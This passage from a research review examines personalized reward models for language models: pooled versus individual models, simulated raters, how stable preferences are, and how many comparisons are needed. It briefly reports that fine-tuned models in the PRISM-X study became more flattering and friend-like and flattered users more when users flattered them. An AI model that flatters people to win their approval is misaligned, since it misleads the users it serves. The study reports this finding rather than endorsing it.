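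To train P-GenRM, Zhang and colleagues first had o3 write example evaluations. They then used reinforcement learning, giving the model one point for scoring the rater's chosen answer higher and up to half a point for covering the rater's stated criteria. If a rater had stated no criteria, a language model inferred some from past choices. P-GenRM therefore learns to predict the criteria a rater would have stated, and can work without any stated preferences.

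The main test used real people's choices, taken from *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025). The data came from 720 PRISM participants and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. Every method in this table used a language model with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no information about the rater | 56.4% | 52.0% |
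| Prompted judge with past choices | 58.5% | 56.2% |
| Prompted judge that first writes a persona and criteria | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM with 16 scoring schemes and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

A persona and criteria clearly helped the prompted judge, but it still did worse than a pooled model given no information about the individual. P-GenRM needed training to beat the pooled model. The gains for ordinary users would probably be smaller, because the test used users and comparisons chosen as ones for which personalization should matter.

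P-GenRM also depends on having enough of a rater's past choices. On Chatbot Arena, it scored 59.8% with one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With only one or two, it did worse than the pooled model.

### Several scoring schemes and similar users

One persona may be a bad guess, so P-GenRM can write several for the same rater, each with its own criteria. It can also score the answers as if the rater were someone similar. To find similar people, it groups users into 50 clusters by their inferred preferences, assigns the rater to the nearest one and picks the members most like the rater. With m scoring schemes for the rater and n similar users, an answer's final score is

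average of the m scores + average of the n scores

With 16 of the rater's own schemes and no similar users, P-GenRM's accuracy on Chatbot Arena rose from 72.7% to 73.9%. Adding eight similar users raised it to 75.9%, but with 16 it fell to 72.6%. The formula gives similar users the same total weight however many there are, so accuracy presumably fell because the extra users were less like the rater. With eight similar users and none of the rater's own schemes, accuracy was only 66.9% on Chatbot Arena and 57.7% on PRISM. This is good evidence that P-GenRM uses information about the individual and isn't just a better general judge.

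Zhang and colleagues also tested P-GenRM on LaMP-QA, a set of personal questions from online forums. Six language models answered the questions, and the test measured how closely a reward model's ranking of the six matched a reference ranking. P-GenRM's average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a far larger language model. This difference is the smallest the measure can show when six models are ranked in each of three subject areas. The reference ranking came from scores given by three language models, two of which were among the six being ranked, so the test doesn't measure agreement with human raters.

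### Past choices in the prompt or in the model

Even when a language model is given a rater's past choices, its predictions may not depend on which answers the rater preferred. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, trained reward models with four past comparisons in the prompt, then reversed the labels "chosen" and "rejected" so that the history supported the opposite prediction. The models changed their predictions only 14% of the time. Telling them to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help.

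Their alternative, preference-aligned test-time training, uses the comparisons to change the model itself. Let k⁺ and k⁻ be the lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected answers inside the network. For each past comparison, the method updates a table of weights W:

W ← W + ηv(k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ

η is the size of the step, and v is a direction associated with higher reward. If a new answer has the representation k, the update changes its reward in proportion to (k⁺ − k⁻) · k, at least in a network with one such table. An answer therefore gains reward if it resembles the chosen answer more than the rejected one. Reversing the label reverses the change exactly. When Wang and colleagues reversed the labels, this method's predictions changed 78% of the time.

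All three benchmarks use simulated raters. UF-P-2 has two types, one that always prefers the more helpful answer and one that always prefers the more honest answer. UF-P-4 adds a type that prefers answers that follow instructions better and another that prefers more truthful answers. PersonalLLM creates each rater from a different weighted mix of ten reward models. The table lists accuracy first for a model with half a billion parameters, then for one with a billion.

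| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9%, 49.9% | 58.4%, 58.5% | 48.8%, 50.0% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 53.3%, 51.9% | 60.5%, 60.1% | 51.1%, 56.0% |
| Written summary of past choices | 51.8%, 51.4% | 58.9%, 58.7% | 50.7%, 50.8% |
| Meta reward modeling | 69.6%, 70.7% | 59.4%, 62.3% | 58.2%, 57.4% |
| Test-time training | 75.4%, 74.5% | 64.0%, 64.6% | 61.3%, 62.5% |

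Prompting did badly on UF-P-2, even though the model only has to identify which of two types the rater is. With the rater's past choices in the prompt, the smaller model got 97% of its training comparisons right but only 53% of new ones. It had apparently learned to use other cues in the history, such as which questions the rater had seen.

These results are evidence against giving very small models a list of past choices. They provide little evidence about stated preferences, because even the written summaries came from past choices. The models were also much smaller than P-GenRM, and a larger model might interpret the labels correctly.

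### A faithful judge with the wrong description

A text-based judge can partly mistake general quality for personal fit. *APM* (2026) had a language model rate how well answers were personalized. The judge gave a large model's answers scores 16 to 30% higher than a small model's, although neither model knew anything about the user.

A language model's judgments of what a user prefers may also contradict one another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests this with prices. If a model predicts that a user would pay up to $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also predict that the user would be indifferent between them when the second is $10 cheaper. Asking for comparisons may be safer than asking for numbers. In *LILO* (2025), which uses people's written feedback to search for outcomes they like, a language model gave more reliable estimates when it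 compared outcomes in pairs than when it scored them directly.

Better judges can fix such errors, but not those caused by a description that misstates how the rater decides. One of Li and colleagues' participants wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu, which a judge that followed the rule perfectly would have rejected.

Suppose the description favors the rater's actual choice in a share q of comparisons, and the judge picks the answer that the description favors in a share f. If the two kinds of error are independent, the judge matches the rater in

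fq + (1 − f)(1 − q)

of comparisons. With q = 0.7 and f = 0.9, this is 66%. A perfect judge would raise it only to 70%, while a description with q = 0.8 would raise it to 74% with the same imperfect judge.

A description can also be true but incomplete. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who doesn't want to share their real-time location but wants to keep their family updated. A service that automatically sends a location pin on arrival meets the literal request, but the user may object to any automatic record of their movements.

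Letting people correct the description is less of a safeguard than it seems. In Fell's study, participants toned down flattering claims and tested their agents on sample questions. Ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. But on new questions, some agents took the same side as their person every time, and others almost never did. People sometimes neither supported nor opposed a proposal, but the agents always took a side. When a person and their agent took opposite sides on slowing car charging while renewable power was scarce, the agent was always in favor.

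Participants couldn't see this pattern, because each saw only their own agent, usually after fixing its worst answers. Corrections could also go too far. One participant opposed a discounted energy tariff for poorer households, so Fell added this to the description. The agent then opposed a later proposal involving such a tariff, on which the participant was neutral. (Some of the mismatch may be due to people changing their minds about an unfamiliar subject.)

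### Words as a prior

One reply to this objection is to treat the description as a prior, a starting estimate that the rater's choices can overturn. For a fixed candidate set, the description can supply the initial probabilities for active selection. Suppose it gives one of eight candidates a probability of 0.65 and the others 0.05 each, but the rater's choices follow one of the others. With a 20% error rate, two choices that agree with the true candidate and contradict the favored one multiply the odds between them by 16, from 13 to 1 against the true candidate to 16 to 13 in its favor. If the description had given the other seven a probability of zero, no number of choices could have raised it. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) similarly combines comparisons with optional written feedback to match a user with a language model.

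Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, tested the idea on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing movies. A language model first named ten qualities on which the options differ, such as emotional depth in movies. In the groups that gave feedback, the program responded to each choice with three guesses about what the person liked. Some people could only accept or remove the guesses, while others could adjust them on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The program then found the weights θ that minimized

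−Σ log P(choice) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖²

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty, and the second discourages large weights. The third pulls the weights toward θ̄, the values implied by the person's feedback, with strength μ. Each new choice adds to the first term while μ stays fixed, so the feedback matters most when the person has made few choices.

After 20 choices, accepting or removing guesses raised accuracy on dilemmas by 4.5 percentage points over a model fitted to the choices alone, and adjusting them raised it by 2.3. On movies, adjusting guesses raised accuracy by 2.6 points, while accepting or removing them made no reliable difference. The advantage shrank as raters made more choices. The words helped most when they had only a weak influence on the model, and the program's setting during the sessions gave them too much.

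These people were reacting to guesses about a choice they had just made, which is probably easier than describing their tastes from scratch. Even so, they preferred the summaries based on their feedback in every condition, including the one where it hadn't improved predictions. So a rater's approval of a description is poor evidence that it predicts their choices, and a few held-out comparisons would be a better check.

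The method may also work less well for chatbot answers, which Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't test with people. The named qualities captured about 15% of the variation among dilemmas and among movies, but only 6% among chatbot answers.

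## Using one pooled model, and whether raters differ enough to need their own

Every method described so far uses some of a rater's time to learn how that person differs from others. A pooled model needs none of that time, and it has been hard to outperform. Two shared-component models and small language models given the person's past choices all predicted the choices of real PRISM participants less well than a pooled model did. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a reanalysis of the PRISM ratings, found that personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a stronger pooled model improved them by 1.11.

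### The case for pooling

The main argument for a pooled model is that one rater gives too little data to train a model on. In PRISM, 1,500 people gave 68,371 ratings, about 46 each. Nearly everyone wants an answer that is correct and addresses the question, but a model needs far more than 46 ratings to learn to recognize one.

What a rater loses through pooling depends on how far they are from the average. Suppose raters differ only in how much they like formality, and each question pairs a formal answer with a casual one that the average rater likes equally well. Let d be the extra reward that one particular rater gives to the formal answer. The pooled model is wrong by d however many questions this rater answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an estimate from n of the rater's own choices has a typical error of about 2/√n, so it tends to do better only if

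n > 4/d²

A rater with d = 0.5 picks the formal answer 62% of the time, and a personal estimate becomes worth using after about 16 choices. A rater with d = 0.2 picks it 55% of the time and would have to make about 100 choices. Real questions rarely isolate one trait, which raises the number of choices needed. A program can avoid the worst errors by starting from the pooled model and moving away from it only as evidence builds up, but after ten choices it will still be close to the pooled model.

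Inconsistent choices also make it easy to infer preferences that raters don't have. If a rater who doesn't care about formality picks at random in ten comparisons, there is about a one-in-three chance that they will choose the same style at least seven times. A personal model fitted to those ten choices would learn a preference for that style. In a pooled model, such accidents mostly cancel out across raters.

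A pooled model doesn't have to treat everyone alike either, because its scores depend on the prompt. Kirk and colleagues point out that people with different preferences tend to ask about different things. If programmers like terse answers and people looking for comfort like warm ones, a pooled model can learn to favor terse answers about code and warm ones about grief. A personal model can improve on this only where people prefer different answers to the same prompt.

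### PRISM-X

Kirk and colleagues tested this on people who had supplied the personal data themselves. The original PRISM participants rated answers from 21 language models in 2023. In September 2025, 530 of them, from 52 countries, came back to compare four models without knowing which was which:

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small, publicly available language model from Meta.
- The pooled model was the base model after further training on everyone's PRISM ratings.
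- The individual model had the same training, but the program also learned a code for each person, which it placed in front of their prompts. Each code was a weighted sum of components shared across people, as in a shared-component reward model.
- The prompted model received a written description of the person. This contained either demographic facts alone or those facts and GPT-4o's summary of the person's profile, conversations and ratings. Some participants got a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

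These models write answers instead of scoring them, so the study tests personal reward models only indirectly. It shows whether using a person's data leads to answers that person prefers, but not how well a reward model would predict their choices.

Each participant held four rounds of conversation, one each on anything they liked, their values, a controversial subject and their emotional wellbeing. The original study did not include emotional wellbeing. In each round, they sent one prompt to all four models and picked the best answer. They then talked with every model for at least two minutes in total, ranked the four, rated them from 0 to 100 and named the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription.

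| Model | Best first answer | Rating compared with base | Weekly price compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

The pooled model achieved three quarters of the individual model's gain in ratings. When participants chose between these two models' first answers, they picked the individual model's 53% of the time. Neither that difference nor the ten-cent difference in price was quite statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. After the full conversations, participants did not rank either model first reliably more often than the other. Only the 0-to-100 ratings differed reliably, by 1.5 points.

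Much of the pooled model's success may reflect a common taste for longer answers. First answers from the two fine-tuned models averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted one. An extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of being chosen by 1.57. At that rate, the 49-character gap between the fine-tuned and base models would raise the odds by about 25%, compared with the pooled model's observed advantage of 31% over the base model. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model's lead shrank more than the individual model's, and the individual model still beat the base model on all three main measures. So the individual model probably learned something besides length from its data.

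Fine-tuning also made the models more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, by about half a point on ten-point scales. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with these traits, and pooling ratings does not correct for a weakness that most people share.

The prompted model's last place is weak evidence against written descriptions. Its answers were the shortest, and once Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, its disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer statistically significant. They also note that they used small models and hadn't optimized the prompts.

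Kirk and colleagues had expected a larger gap between the individual and pooled models, since a model trained on people who want contradictory things might suit nobody. They suggest the gap was smaller because most people's preferences have a lot in common. Participants may also have returned to the same subjects as two years before, which would let the pooled model adapt to each person through their prompts. The original ratings were also limited because the 2023 models were instructed to stay under 50 words, which gave participants little chance to show a taste for detail or elaborate formatting.

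### Simulated participants

Much of the evidence for personal models comes from simulated raters, so Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated participants. GPT-4o played each participant, using the person's demographics, values and description of a good AI system. In one version, it read the participant's actual conversations and ranked the four models. In the other, it held its own conversations before ranking the models.

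The simulated participants reproduced the overall results very well, with the four models' estimated strengths correlating with the human results at 0.99 when GPT-4o read the real conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. But on the comparison that matters most here, the version that read the real conversations ranked the pooled model above the individual one, the reverse of the human result.

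Predictions for particular people were much worse:

| Who ranked the models | Rank correlation with the person's ranking | Same favorite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, after reading the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| The same person, judged by their ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A correlation of 0.22 means GPT-4o ordered about 61% of the pairs correctly. The order in which it saw the models also heavily influenced its rankings. After its own conversations, it ranked the model it saw first as best 44.9% of the time and the model it saw last 7.2% of the time, while people's first choices were spread almost evenly across the four positions.

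The simulated participants also often chose general policy debates, such as universal basic income, while real people brought up abortion, immigration and recent news. They resembled one another far more closely than real participants did, and wrote in polished prose. They also flattered the models, which real participants almost never did. When real participants did become more flattering, the models tended to flatter them more in return, but the models responded to flattery from simulated participants by flattering less.

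Simulations can therefore overstate or understate the need for personal models. Researchers who give simulated raters opposite tastes build in that need, while those who use a language model to simulate hundreds of people may miss much of their real variety.

### How stable a person's judgments are

A rater's preferences must also last long enough for a personal model to be useful. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, a question they can be expected to take seriously. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, drinking habits and the years of life a transplant would add.

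Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, over as long as two weeks. Six pairs came up twice in every session, in a changed layout so that people wouldn't recognize them. The results cover the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. By the formula that Gordon and colleagues used for self-agreement, two answers to the same question would disagree roughly 11% to 32% of the time. People were most consistent when seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other. They changed their minds more on pairs with several facts on each side, and people who weighed more facts were less consistent. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes depend on how hard a person finds the choice and how they make it, so they aren't just random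 noise.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was only −0.12. Fitting errors make some disagreement inevitable with 60 answers per model, but those errors don't depend on how much time has passed, so the decline suggests that some people changed how they decided.

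The 147 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively stable came to rely more on the fact they considered most important. Another 153 were unstable on both measures, and the weight they gave to different facts changed considerably between sessions. Models fitted to individuals in this second group had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than those fitted to individuals in the first. The second group's models also made more errors as more time passed since the training session, and this trend was clear for three of the four sessions tested.

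A model fitted once may therefore go out of date within days. Asking the rater a few new questions now and then would reveal this, because a change in preferences makes accuracy fall over time, while constant random error lowers it from the start. Whether the model should follow the change is less clear. Someone who considers fewer facts in the fifth session may have worked out what matters or may just be tired. Keswani and colleagues argue that choices alone can't show which, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

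The study also found that models fitted to one person made fewer errors than a pooled model in all four groups, even the one with the least stable preferences. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the pooled model was a fine-tuned GPT-2, an old language model, while the personal ones were neural networks built for this kind of data. The personal models also had far more data per person than a typical chatbot would have, because each person judged at least 180 pairs, all described by the same eight facts.

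### Choosing among answers for a known user

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Zervas, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence for personalization. It estimates users' preferences and uses the estimates to compare routers, programs that choose among answers that several language models have already written. This is close to best-of-N selection with a reward model, except that the answers come from different models.

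The baseline always returns the answer of the single language model with the highest average value for users. Against this baseline, a router that uses only the prompt has a predicted win rate of 54%, and one that also uses the user's preferences reaches 65%. Since an even match would be 50%, the user's preferences account for 11 of the 15 points gained. The personalized router reaches this rate while choosing models with lower average benchmark scores, which suggests that a model most people like less can still write the best answer for a particular user.

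The win rates are predictions because Zervas calculated them from estimated preferences instead of counting how often users picked one answer over the other. Such predictions are too high if the same estimates are used both to choose an answer and to grade it. Suppose a user likes ten answers equally, but random errors give the answers' estimated rewards a standard deviation of 0.5. A router that picks the answer with the highest estimate would have a predicted win rate of about 69% against the other nine, although the true rate is 50%. These errors may be much smaller in practice, but 65% should still count as a forecast of what users would choose.

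Zervas also tried keeping the baseline model and stating the user's preferences in its prompt, which did about as well as personalized routing. A likely reason is that both methods use the same information about the user, and one capable model can produce many of the differences between models, such as shorter answers or a warmer tone. Combining the two methods did better than either alone, so the other models seem to add something that prompting the baseline doesn't produce.

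This complicates the case against pooling. The results support using information about the user, but a developer could do that with a single shared model and a few lines of text. Routing worked less well when the router chose a language model before seeing any answers, because it had to predict what each model would write. Getting the full benefit therefore requires generating several answers to every prompt.

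### Personalized answers that people don't prefer

Using information about a user doesn't guarantee a better answer. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, studied three steps of personalization using 550 real conversations by 50 chatbot users. A language model listed facts about each user, selected those relevant to a new prompt, and used them in its answer. People judged the results of every step.

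Each step had problems. People judged 22% more of the extracted facts doubtful or wrong when the facts came from real conversations instead of artificial ones. More than half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralizations, such as concluding that someone was learning French because they had asked for one translation. In another case, a model concluded from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. Language models also marked 20 to 40% more facts as relevant than people did.

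In the last step, people judged the personalized answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, but language models acting as judges widely rated the personalized answers as better. Training reward models on the human ratings didn't solve this. Their scores correlated only modestly with people's ratings of the personalized answers, so a developer who used those scores to choose how to personalize could easily choose badly.

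The study is weaker evidence against personal models than it first appears. "No better" includes ties, so people may have preferred the personalized answers about as often as the generic ones, or more often. The conversations came from a public collection that identifies users only by scrambled internet addresses, so other people had to judge the answers for them, and these judges may not have known what the users would have liked. Two judges of the extracted facts also often disagreed, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.31, where 1 is perfect. If people agree as little about answers, no reward model could predict their ratings very well.

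Some of the errors are also easy to fix. In a small test on 250 extracted facts, Zhang, Liu and August trained a program to flag unsupported ones and sent those back for correction. The share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

### Why the results differ

Zervas measures both routers against a model that isn't personalized, so the comparable figures from PRISM-X are those against the base model. Counting only the first answers for which participants picked one of the two models being compared, the pooled model beat the base model 56% of the time and the individual model beat it 59% of the time. Knowing the user therefore added 11 points in Zervas and about 3 in PRISM-X.

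Slips may explain part of the difference. If Zervas's predictions leave them out, a 20% slip rate would shrink the 11-point gap to about 7 points. Errors in the estimated preferences could shrink it further.

Variety in the answers probably explains more. PRISM-X gave people answers from closely related models, while Zervas's router could choose among very different ones. Even a perfect model of a rater's taste doesn't help if every available answer suits that taste equally well. *TasteRoute* (2026), which chooses among video generators for each user, offers some direct evidence. When a limit of less than about $1.10 per video ruled out the more expensive generators, the personal and generic versions did about equally well. As the limit rose and more generators became available, the personal version began to outperform the generic one.

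Whether a personal model beats a pooled one also depends on how much data each rater provides. A pooled router did better than TasteRoute's personal router with fewer than ten labeled groups of prompts per user. The personal router overtook it at about ten and was still improving at the largest amount tested. PRISM participants averaged only about five conversations each, while the kidney study had hundreds of choices per person.

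Raters' tastes can affect their choices more in some tasks than in others. The kidney study drew most of its patients' characteristics at random, so many pairs had no obvious answer and people with different priorities would choose differently. With chatbot answers, one is often more accurate or complete than the other, and nearly everyone prefers it. In Zhang, Liu and August's study, a language model also had to infer the user's preferences from past conversations and then write a suitable answer, so it could fail even if the user's tastes were strong and stable.

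### An experiment that would separate the explanations

One experiment could vary these factors with the same people. Each rater would make about 200 comparisons on prompts like those they normally send, with some repeated to measure consistency. Researchers would train personal models on each rater's first 5, 20, 50 and 200 choices, and a pooled model on everyone's choices. For each new prompt, every model would select one answer from each of two sets, one written by a single language model and the other by many. The rater would then choose between the personal model's selection and the pooled model's without knowing which was which. A further version would give the pooled model the rater's written preferences.

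The experiment should also include personal models fitted to other raters. If another rater's model does as well as the rater's own, the gain doesn't come from matching the individual. Repeating the test a month later would show whether the advantage lasts.

Researchers would need about 2,200 choices between different answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a small advantage, such as a true win rate of 53% rather than 50%. They would need more if one person's choices tend to go the same way. PRISM-X had only about 1,200 choices in which participants picked one of the two fine-tuned models.

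If the rater's own model beats the pooled model only with the varied set of answers, developers should offer more variety before they collect more personal data. If it wins only after 200 choices, most users would be better off with the pooled model. If it still doesn't win with varied answers, 200 choices and a rater who is consistent on the repeats, the pooled model is good enough for the prompts that person sends.

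## How many comparisons are enough

The number of comparisons needed depends on the decision they have to support. Ten can be enough to rule out a reward model that favors long answers for a rater who hates them, but several hundred may not be enough to separate two good models. The easiest case gives a minimum, which rises as the assumptions about the rater become more realistic.

### From perfect answers to ordinary slips

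Suppose one of K candidate models agrees with the rater about everything, the rater never makes a mistake, and every question splits the remaining candidates evenly. Each answer then halves the list, so finding the right model takes about log₂ K questions, or about 3 for 8 candidates, 7 for 100 and 10 for 1,000.

Slips make each answer worth less. If 20% of the rater's choices depart from the right model's predictions, finding one of 8 candidates takes about 11 questions, as calculated earlier. Dividing the bits needed by the most that one answer can supply gives the counts for other error rates:

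| Choices that depart from the right model | 8 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 |
| 10% | 6 | 13 |
| 20% | 11 | 24 |
| 30% | 25 | 56 |
| 40% | 103 | 229 |

Going from 8 candidate models to 100 only roughly doubles the number of comparisons needed, while raising the error rate from 20% to 40% multiplies it by nearly ten.

Becoming nearly certain usually takes a few more answers than this, because the last questions are the least informative. Once one candidate has a probability of 90%, the best remaining question is one where its prediction differs from those of all the others, and the answer gives only about 0.10 bits of information.

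A bigger problem is the assumption that one of the candidate models matches the rater's preferences apart from slips. In practice, the best reward model might predict 70% of a person's choices and the runner-up 65%. Many of their errors would then come from differences between the models' preferences and the rater's, and the two models would make many of the same errors.

### Telling a 70% model from a 65% model

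Suppose these two models order 20% of pairs differently. On the other 80%, they are both right or both wrong, so the rater's answers there can't show which is better. Where they disagree, exactly one is right. The better model must be right alone on 12.5% of all pairs and the other on 7.5%, because these shares add up to 20% and differ by 5 points. The better model is therefore right on 62.5% of the disagreements.

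A program that keeps the model with more wins can still be unlucky. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how often an average strays far from its expected value. After m answers on disagreements, the chance that the better model isn't ahead is at most

e^(−2m(0.625 − 0.5)²) = e^(−m/32)

This falls to 5% at m = 96. The program has both models' scores, so it can find the pairs on which they disagree before the rater starts, and 96 answers are enough. If the pairs are chosen at random, the models disagree on only one in five, so the rater has to answer about 480.

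More generally, let g be the gap in accuracy, D the share of pairs on which the models disagree, and δ the chance of a wrong pick that the rater will accept. Then

answers needed on disagreements = 2D² ln(1/δ) / g²

and random questions take 1/D times as many. For a 5% chance of error, this gives:

| Gap in accuracy | Pairs ordered differently | Answers on disagreements | Answers on random pairs |
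|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40% | 24 | 60 |
| 5 points | 20% | 96 | 480 |
| 1 point | 20% | about 2,400 | about 12,000 |

Hoeffding's bound overestimates the number of answers needed. For the 5-point gap, it gives 96, while an exact calculation gives 43. A program that stops as soon as one model leads by six wins needs only about 22 answers on average and picks the worse model 4.5% of the time, although an unlucky session can run much longer.

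Adding candidates again raises the total only moderately. If the best of eight models leads each of the other seven by 5 points and disagrees with each on 20% of pairs, the bound for random questions rises from 480 to about 790.

### Settling for a good model

The last row of that table is a good reason not to insist on the best model, because the rater would have to answer 2,400 questions for a gain that affects one comparison in 100.

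After 21 answers on disagreements, a program would pick the worse model about 12% of the time if the gap is 5 points and 41% of the time if it is 1 point. Averaged over all sessions, the loss is about 0.6 points in the first case and 0.4 in the second, because mistakes are more common when the gap is narrower but each one loses fewer points. So a few dozen well-chosen answers can be enough to find a model close to the best in the set, even if they aren't enough to be confident that it is the best.

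### What published methods needed

Most published counts are in this range, although they come from very different tasks. In *T-POP*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two answers to each prompt, one following the current estimate of the user's taste and the other also exploring where that estimate was uncertain. Each choice between the answers was used to retrain a small reward network that steered the next two. GPT-4o played users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers. In the tests with concise answers, scores rose steeply over the first 20 choices, peaked between 40 and 60, and then leveled off or fell slightly.

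In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) used a simulated robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop and a person. The robot had already seen demonstrations that neglected one consideration, such as distance from the laptop. Twelve participants, who had been told the goals of the task, then answered ten questions about each neglected consideration.

*PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) put some of a real evaluator's past judgments in a language model's prompt. For most evaluators, their own examples worked better than another evaluator's, and the advantage was largest with four to eight examples. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated people with several priorities who could answer that they were undecided.

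| Method | What it identifies | Answers | Rater | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barreto and colleagues | Weights on 32 components | 10 | Simulated | 71% accuracy, compared with 63% for a pooled model |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Weights on learned components | 5 | Simulated | Better predictions than a pooled model |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Weights on learned components | 15 | 28 people | Personalized answer preferred to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time |
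| Pădurean and colleagues | One answer from a pool | 10 | Crowd workers | Chosen answer preferred to the default 85.8% of the time, for food |
| AMPLe | Weights on four attributes | 20 to 40 | Simulated | Estimate of the weights settles |
| Qu and colleagues | A reward network that steers writing | 20 to 60 | GPT-4o | Score from a separate reward model |
| Merker and colleagues | Weights for a robot's movements | 10 per task | 12 people given goals | True reward of the movements ranked highest |
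| *PERSONAJUDGE* | Examples for a prompt | 4 to 8 | Real evaluators | Largest advantage over another evaluator's examples |
| Flanigan and Si | Weights on five priorities | 25 | Simulated | Total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a possible 2 |
| Kay and colleagues | One classifier from a list | Under 25 in over half of cases | True labels | Within one point of the best accuracy |

Only the last row involves selection from a fixed list, and its labels are facts rather than opinions. The results with real people mostly show whether a method beats a default, which is a much easier target than a 95% chance of finding the best model.

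A different kind of count comes from Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*. Their method fits the weights of a reward function with n terms, such as trip time and cost. It starts with a region that contains all plausible weights and invents two outcomes whose comparison cuts the region roughly in half. The number of questions grows in proportion to

n log κ, where κ = nR/ε

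R is the radius of the starting region, and ε is the error the designer will tolerate. With five terms, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 45 comparisons, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring a constant factor. Reducing ε to 0.001 raises this only to about 61, while doubling the number of terms and keeping ε at 0.01 raises it to about 100.

This efficiency depends on perfect answers, as with UserAlign. A person who answers 5% of questions wrongly has only a one in ten chance of answering 45 without a mistake. The method also can't detect mistakes, because every question splits the region that is still possible, so neither answer can contradict the earlier ones.

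### Why short histories can still fail

Studies of real conversations seem to contradict these small numbers. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that estimates of individual PRISM participants' weights were hard to reproduce. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) found that a person's own weights predicted their choices about as well as another person's weights did.

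Part of the explanation is that a model can make good choices with inaccurate weights. Flanigan and Si's simulations show this clearly. In one experiment, people had to choose even when they were undecided, and did so by tossing a coin, following their top priority or favoring the option most like themselves. The learned weights were off by 14 to 24% of the largest possible error. Yet decisions based on them lost only 0.5 to 2.6% of the available value on average. (The worst single decision was much worse, with a loss of 17 to 39%.)

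Measuring a weight also takes more data than detecting a strong preference. In the earlier example with formal and casual answers, the typical error after n choices was about 2/√n, which is 0.63 after ten choices and 0.29 after 46, the average number of ratings in PRISM. A simulated user who nearly always picks the shorter answer has a preference far larger than these errors, so a few choices reveal it. A weight of 0.2 on formality is smaller than both errors, so a person with that weight would look much like someone with no preference.

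The questions also differ, because a program can offer two answers that vary mainly in length, while answers in an ordinary conversation usually differ in accuracy, tone and length together. Five to 20 comparisons can therefore be enough to improve on a default for someone with pronounced tastes, but too few to measure all of a typical user's weights. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found stable differences between participants, even though it couldn't estimate each person's weights reliably.

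### Whether chosen questions beat random ones

If two models remain and they disagree on a fraction D of pairs, showing the rater only those pairs cuts the number of comparisons needed by a factor of 1/D. That factor is five if the models disagree on 20% of pairs and two if they disagree on half. Active selection should therefore help most near the end, when the remaining candidates are similar. The earlier results are consistent with modest savings. PReF did as well with 15 chosen questions as with more than 40 random ones, and UserAlign beat random questions by nine percentage points after ten questions about food.

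The best theoretical case comes from *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Its program estimates a range of plausible values for the reward gap between the two answers in each pair. If the whole range is above zero, it is already clear which answer people prefer, however wide the range is. The program therefore selects for comparison the pair whose range would have to shrink most to exclude zero.

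The paper gives an example with several unrelated pairs, one of which is nearly a tie. Suppose there are ten pairs, nine with a reward gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. An older method based only on the width of each range keeps collecting answers on all ten, so the total number of answers grows in proportion to 10/0.1², or 1,000. The new rule stops collecting answers on the easy pairs once they are settled, so the total grows in proportion to 10 + 1/0.1², or 110. For a related but more complicated algorithm, the researchers proved that the main term in the number of answers is within a constant factor of the minimum for any method. The constant depends on how lopsided the clearest preferences are.

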